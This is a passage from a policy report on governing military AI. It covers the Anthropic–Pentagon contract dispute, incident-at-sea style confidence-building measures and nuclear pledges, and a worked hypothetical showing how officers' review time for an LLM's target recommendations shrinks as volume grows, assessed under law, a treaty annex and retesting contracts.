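| **Moderate technological change** | The state develops technology together with companies (1990s) | The state builds up its own expertise (mid to late 2010s) |
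| **Fast technological change** | Companies largely regulate themselves (2000s to mid-2010s) | The state sets strict rules for companies (early 2020s) |

Each arrangement caused dissatisfaction, so none lasted. In the second period, for example, the US Army treated Boeing as more of a partner than usual in Future Combat Systems, a programme to network manned and unmanned vehicles. The Pentagon had trouble overseeing the work, and the programme was a costly failure. When the Pentagon later tried to build more in-house expertise, it struggled to compete with companies for staff.

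The theory explains why governments keep changing their minds, but the evidence comes from one country over about 30 years. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Johansen and Kruck rate technological change in the mid to late 2010s as moderate, partly because the number of AI patents levelled off, but many researchers remember those years for rapid advances in machine learning.

Companies can also try to restrict how the state uses their AI. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told officials to put a right to "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept that term.

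Anthropic refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate within the law. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, so the company remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case went on.

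Both sides had a point. Voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and an army cannot rely on a supplier that might withdraw a tool in wartime. But "any lawful use" makes the law the only limit, and the law is unclear about targeting software and barely addresses what a language model may advise in a crisis. A contract with that clause can therefore be lawful and still do nothing for stability or safety.

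The dispute also shows that a single supplier can achieve little when the customer has alternatives. Companies can also change their own terms. Google's 2018 AI principles excluded weapons, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2025. A supplier's restrictions can delay a use of AI and bring it to public attention, but they are a poor substitute for rules that apply to every supplier.

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, observe that companies in Britain have no duty to make sure their products comply with the law of war, although the government may use only systems that do. Because companies now start much of the development themselves, they could spend years on a system that the defence ministry must either redesign at great expense or use at the risk of breaking the law.

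The ministry's main guidance on AI does little to prevent this. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in its section on legal and ethical questions. They want the ministry to work out what the law requires of AI systems and to tell companies early and in detail. Goussac and Boulanin similarly want governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing methods. Outsiders could then compare countries' standards. Publication might also help an enemy find a system's weaknesses, so governments would probably keep some figures secret.

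### Encounters at sea and advance notice

Even if the patrol boat passed every national test, a rival's navy would know little about how it behaves. Confidence-building measures reduce the risk that one side misreads the other. GC REAIM's model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of accidents between their ships and aircraft. It forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels, and officers from the two navies met regularly to discuss how it was working.

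The agreement did not limit either side's fleet. The commission attributes the agreement's success to its narrow aim of preventing an accidental clash from growing into a war that neither side wanted. The rules also covered behaviour a captain could see from the bridge, so neither navy needed to inspect the other.

Similar rules could cover unmanned boats. Navies might agree that the boats must signal their identity, keep a minimum distance from crewed ships and never point a weapon at them in peacetime. A hotline would let one side report a malfunction before the other side responded. The other side would have to decide whether to believe the report, because a government could blame a deliberate provocation on a software fault. Audit trails could help it check the report if governments were willing to show them to a rival.

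The commission wants states to negotiate a legally binding agreement on military AI incidents, with some openness about AI in peacetime. A binding agreement would be harder to abandon, but negotiating it could take years. Two navies could start with an informal code for unmanned vessels and turn it into a treaty if it worked. Neither a code nor a treaty would help much with software inside a headquarters, where a foreign observer cannot see that an incident has happened.

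Advance notice also works better for activities that rivals can observe than for changes to software. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that a test would not be mistaken for an attack. States could likewise announce large exercises with autonomous boats or drones, and rivals could confirm by satellite that they took place. Notice of a change to targeting software would be much harder to confirm and would reveal more, so few armed forces would give it.

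### Promises on nuclear weapons

In the best-known confidence-building measure on military AI, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since neither had announced any plan to do otherwise. But two rivals publicly accepted the same limit, which gives diplomats a starting point and would make a later reversal more awkward.

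The statement has no means of verification and, like the other nuclear pledges, does not cover the advice behind the decision. GC REAIM wants states to go further and agree "at a legally binding level" that the decision must remain under human control. Yet it adds that states could do this through national policy declarations, which a new government can usually withdraw. It also says that all five of the largest established nuclear powers have made such a commitment, but the two documents it cites cover only the United States, Britain, France and China, leaving out Russia.

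Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a formal ban on AI making launch decisions, even under human supervision. They would also either ban AI from advising on nuclear strategy or place tight technical restrictions on it. Limiting such advice comes closer to addressing the risk that the crisis experiments with language models revealed. But a rival could not check whether a president's staff had consulted a chatbot, and the staff could do so without the president knowing.

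A national law would bind a government more firmly than a joint statement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider a 2023 bill in the US Senate a good starting point. If Congress passed such a law, American courts and committees could enforce it, but China would still have to trust them to do so.

### Expert communities and shared standards

Practical measures might also prepare the way for stronger agreements. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Maas argues that organised communities of experts can start the process of arms control. The precedent dates from the Cold War, when American scientists and strategists came to believe that defences against nuclear missiles could make both superpowers less safe, because each would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. They brought the idea into their own government and discussed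 it with Soviet colleagues, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Such a community helps by agreeing on what the problem is and having a workable proposal ready when politicians become interested, which Vaynman argues may happen after a change of leader. A group that had already worked out how to test an unmanned vessel, or what an audit trail should contain, could save negotiators a year or more.

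A community of this kind is forming around military AI, but it is small. GC REAIM's commissioners include Payne, who ran the nuclear crisis games, and Horowitz. Its advisers include Maas, Afina, Persi Paoli, Boulanin, Assaad, Dorsey and Liivoja. Because they all belong to the same small group, their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent publications would be. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that people who build AI systems remain underrepresented in these discussions. Many of those people work for companies that sell to armed forces, a conflict of interest that was less common among the nuclear physicists.

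Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary international consortium that would give experts a permanent role. Member states would agree on standards for testing AI systems that contribute to lethal decisions, and revise them as the technology changed. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal secrets. The consortium could move much faster than a treaty conference, and small countries could adopt standards they lack the staff to write.

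The researchers compare this to how engineers maintain internet protocols, but the comparison has an important weakness. A device that ignores a protocol usually fails to connect, so its maker finds out at once and has a strong reason to fix it. An army that skips half of the agreed tests can still use its software, and nobody outside may ever know. The researchers also say the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but auditors would then need some of the access that governments had been promised they could refuse.

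Legislatures can close part of this gap at home. The British parliament's defence committee has questioned ministers and companies about military AI, and the US Congress has auditors who regularly criticise weapons programmes. People with security clearance could read test results and audit trails that foreign inspectors will never see. Legislatures could also write the most important controls into law, so that a minister could not remove them alone. These measures would do little to reassure a rival, but they would protect the army's soldiers, and civilians near its targets, from software that nobody had properly tested.

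## One targeting system under all three approaches

Suppose an army buys a language model to summarise intelligence reports, while analysts look for targets themselves. An update then lets the model recommend targets. This system is invented, but the US military used AI for both tasks in the war on Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The army requires an officer to approve every recommendation before a strike, and gives the job to ten officers who each work eight hours a day.

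Together the officers have 4,800 minutes a day to review the model's recommendations. At first the model makes 200 a day, so each gets 24 minutes. Some months later the commander connects more drones and sensors, and the number rises to 1,000, so each gets 4.8 minutes. Each recommendation now receives four-fifths less scrutiny, although nobody has changed or broken the approval rule.

The number of wrong recommendations that officers approve can grow faster than their workload. Suppose 5% of the model's recommendations are wrong, and officers catch 80% of the errors when they have 24 minutes for each recommendation but only 40% when they have 4.8. At 200 recommendations a day, they approve 2 of the 10 wrong ones. At 1,000 a day, they approve 30 of the 50 wrong ones, which is fifteen times as many errors from five times as many recommendations.

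The army could restore the original scrutiny by employing 50 officers, but one reason to buy such software is to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that a US unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The figure of 1,000 targets a day is not extreme, either. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a statement by Project Maven that it has reached 5,000 targets in one day. At that rate, the ten officers would have less than a minute for each target.

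### The duty of precaution

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which Queguiner treats as the primary source on an attacker's precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. This duty applies fully to every recommendation the targeting system makes, including the first, so the commander and the army's lawyers have to comply with it immediately.

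They would probably disagree about what is feasible. When Algeria joined the protocol, it declared that "feasible" depends on the circumstances, information and means available at the time, according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The commander could therefore argue that ten officers with 1,000 recommendations had only 4.8 minutes for each. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot excuse missing precautions by citing time pressure it created. That argument is convincing here because the same officers were spending 24 minutes on each target until the commander raised the number of recommendations.

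Spending less time on a target does not prove a breach, however. If the officers used to spend most of their time opening files that the software now puts on one screen, they might check a target just as well in less time. A court might decide whether there was a breach, but probably only years later.

The duty also gives officers little help with errors they cannot see. The model that recommends a target also wrote the summary that an officer might use to check it. The ICRC warns that when several decision-support systems build on one another, an error in one can spread through the whole process. If the model missed a report that families are sheltering in a warehouse, the summary may omit it too, and an officer can carefully compare the recommendation with the summary without finding the error.

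### An agreement with a technical annex

Suppose the government has joined an agreement whose annex regulates target recommendation and requires at least 15 minutes of review for each recommendation. The update would bring the system under the annex at once, and the later rise in volume would be a clear breach. Ten officers could review at most 320 recommendations a day, and reviewing 1,000 would take 32. The defence ministry would have to hire more officers or limit the model's output, and other members could ask to see its staffing figures.

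The annex works this quickly only if its drafters anticipated the function. If they had listed only autonomous weapons, members would first have to revise the annex, and the change to the chemical schedules took 20 months. If the supplier replaced its model every four months, the army would go through five versions over 20 months.

An officer can also obey a minimum time without doing the work, for instance by leaving one file open while reading another. The army could rename the recommendations "leads" and say that the annex does not apply. Foreign governments would struggle to prove either. Rosen (2024) points out in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* that AI does not necessarily change a weapon's physical signature.

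### A contract that requires retesting

If the contract required retesting after every update, testers would catch the new function before the army used it. They could measure how often the recommendations were right and compare that with human analysts' accuracy. Kane and Chaudhry report that in US evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. They add that the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has narrowed.

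But the contract would not require a retest when the daily number rose from 200 to 1,000, because the commander connected new sensors and nobody updated the model. It needs another trigger for retesting, such as a doubling of the daily number. That retest should include the officers. Kane and Chaudhry want experiments that measure how closely operators scrutinise a system's output at the speed of real operations.

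The reviews in such an experiment need not take long. Officers could review 500 past cases at 24 minutes each (200 hours) and another 500 at 4.8 minutes each (40 hours). Ten officers would finish in three eight-hour days. Finding 1,000 cases in which somebody later established the truth would take longer.

Testing the model alone would also miss bad data, which Kane and Chaudhry consider a more likely cause of the school strike in Minab than a discrete AI error.

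Finally, somebody has to enforce the contract. Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for staff to have new frontier models within 30 days of release. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

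A law could make the checks harder to skip. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require realistic testing, a legal review and written approval from a very senior official before the Pentagon used AI to support lethal targeting. But the bill puts "intelligence fusion" and "target recommendation" in the same category, and it does not expressly require a new approval when an update moves a system from one to the other. The Pentagon could argue that its approval of the summaries already covered the recommendations. The bill is stricter about the autonomous weapons it permits, because the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about any substantial change to their algorithms when it recertified them.

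| | Lawful | Stabilising | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty of precaution** | Covers every strike at once, but a ruling on 4.8 minutes may take years | Sets no limit on speed between rivals | Addresses faults mainly when they endanger civilians |
| **Agreement with annex** | Sets a clear minimum, but officers can meet it without checking anything | Could slow both sides if both join and comply | Can require common tests, but members may revise them too slowly |
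| **Contract with retesting** | Gives lawyers error rates, but misses a rise in volume unless that also triggers a test | Does not bind the rival | Catches many faults before use if the testers are independent |

### When a rival fields the same system

Up to this point the army could correct most of the problem alone, by hiring officers or limiting the model's output. It has fewer options once a rival fields the same system and both sides shorten their decision time. Armies openly pursue this kind of speed. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2025 British forces took a prototype called Project ASGARD to a NATO exercise in Estonia and presented it as a way to cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes.

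Suppose some of the recommendations concern missile batteries that seem about to fire, and each side's system wrongly reports such a battery ten times a year. Officers catch 95% of these false alarms when they have 24 minutes and 60% when they have 4.8 minutes.

| | False alarms missed by the army | False alarms missed by its rival | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take 24 minutes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
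| Only the rival hurries | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Both take 4.8 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If an army stays careful while its rival hurries, the total falls from 8 to 4.5. The rival causes 4 of those 4.5, and no domestic law, test or contract can prevent those 4. The real danger could be greater than this total suggests, because one side's mistakes affect the other. If the rival believes a false alarm and moves its missiles into firing position, the army's system will correctly report a threat, so a system that passes every test could still help start a war.

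Staying careful also puts an army at a disadvantage. If the rival's batteries move every 15 minutes, a strike that takes 24 minutes to approve will usually arrive too late. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes the Pentagon's view that it needs the most capable AI without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* (2026), from George Mason University's Center for Security Policy Studies, warns of destabilising competition over tools that speed up military decision-making.

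Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, adds that states may cut corners on testing if they believe they are in a race. Chang also records the counterargument that military AI spending, only about 0.7% of the US defence budget in 2020, is too small for a true arms race. That figure is old, and commanders may hurry because of what they believe about the enemy, whatever the size of the budget.

Even the legal duty becomes somewhat less demanding when the enemy forces an army to act quickly, because that pressure is one of the circumstances that determine what is feasible. An army cannot easily use haste it chose as an excuse, but each army could now blame the other, perhaps correctly, for its 4.8 minutes.

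Neither government could verify that the other's headquarters was observing a minimum review time, but they could agree to keep certain missiles away from the border, which would give officers on both sides more time. A hotline would also help if the officers had time to use it before deciding.

### How the approaches help and obstruct one another

The 15-minute figure in the annex was a guess. Retests under the contract, run at several speeds, could show where officers start to miss errors and so provide evidence for a better figure. The annex can in turn require the same test of every supplier, so that no company can win business by offering a weaker one. The duty of precaution covers what the contract and the annex both leave out, such as a database that nobody has updated.

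Engineers can also build a rule into the software. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence* argues that legal and policy limits work better as part of a system's interface and workflow than as occasional outside reviews. The hypothetical system could, for example, withhold the approval button until the officer had opened a source the model had not summarised. Officers might learn to click through this step too, so testers would have to check whether it caught errors.

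Detailed standards may also displace the duty they are meant to support. Suppose an officer still has doubts about a warehouse after 15 minutes but approves the strike because the annex requires no more. The army's lawyers later cite the timer as proof of care. The ICRC wants new limits on autonomous weapons to supplement existing law without replacing it. The annex could likewise state that meeting the minimum does not prove that officers took every feasible precaution. That would help in court, but commanders under pressure to strike more targets would still treat the minimum as the norm. Vague texts can have a similar effect. Human Rights Watch fears that summit language about "responsibility" may obscure states' existing duties.

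Retesting can make a system less safe when it delays an update that repairs a dangerous fault. If engineers need one day to stop the model from mistaking ambulances for supply trucks, but the retest takes three weeks, the army must use the faulty version or do without the model until the retest is finished. The contract should let the army switch off the affected function in the meantime. Kane and Chaudhry accept faster, provisional checks on whether an updated model is secure enough for a military network, but they would not relax the separate test of whether the model does what the supplier claims.

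### Two proposals for combining measures

Chang and Rosen both doubt that states will soon agree on a broad treaty, and each proposes a package of smaller measures. Chang would ban a few high-risk uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, and add non-binding technical standards, domestic regulation and hotlines between rivals. The ban would not cover the invented system, because its strikes are conventional and officers approve them, but the standards and domestic rules could. Chang's suggested safeguards include mandatory override functions, but the ten officers can already reject any recommendation. They just don't have time to decide which ones to reject.

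In a 2024 article, Rosen relies more on policy than on new law. Rosen wants governments to widen the Political Declaration on military AI, clarify how existing law applies to each use, share good practices among allies, build confidence with China, and help other states put the standards into effect. The declaration covers military organisations, and Rosen would extend it to intelligence agencies. The extension matters for a system that began by summarising intelligence. If a civilian agency ran the model and passed its targets to the army, the current declaration would not cover the agency's part of the work.

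Each package depends on governments adopting it voluntarily. Chang cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, as evidence that voluntary frameworks can change states' behavior. But nobody outside a headquarters can check how closely an officer is paying attention in the way that customs officers can inspect a shipment. Rosen's plan builds on a declaration that the United States wrote under Biden, and the Trump administration has since declined to sign even the 2026 summit text.

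*AI Decision Support Systems*, a later memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, proposes binding orders within one government. The orders would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to decision-support software, make a named person accountable for each engagement, and require a legal review of the software and careful human review of every AI-generated target. These rules would apply to the invented system as soon as it began recommending targets. However, "careful" sets no minimum time, so the commander could still defend 4.8 minutes as careful.

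The directive may soon change, because in June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it. A US senator, Gallego (2026), asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing. The memo's recommendations also apply only to the United States, so dealing with a rival that has the same system would also require something like Chang's hotlines or the confidence-building that Rosen proposed in 2024. None of the three texts would require anyone to act when the daily number rises from 200 to 1,000, although a limit on recommendations per officer could be added to any of them.
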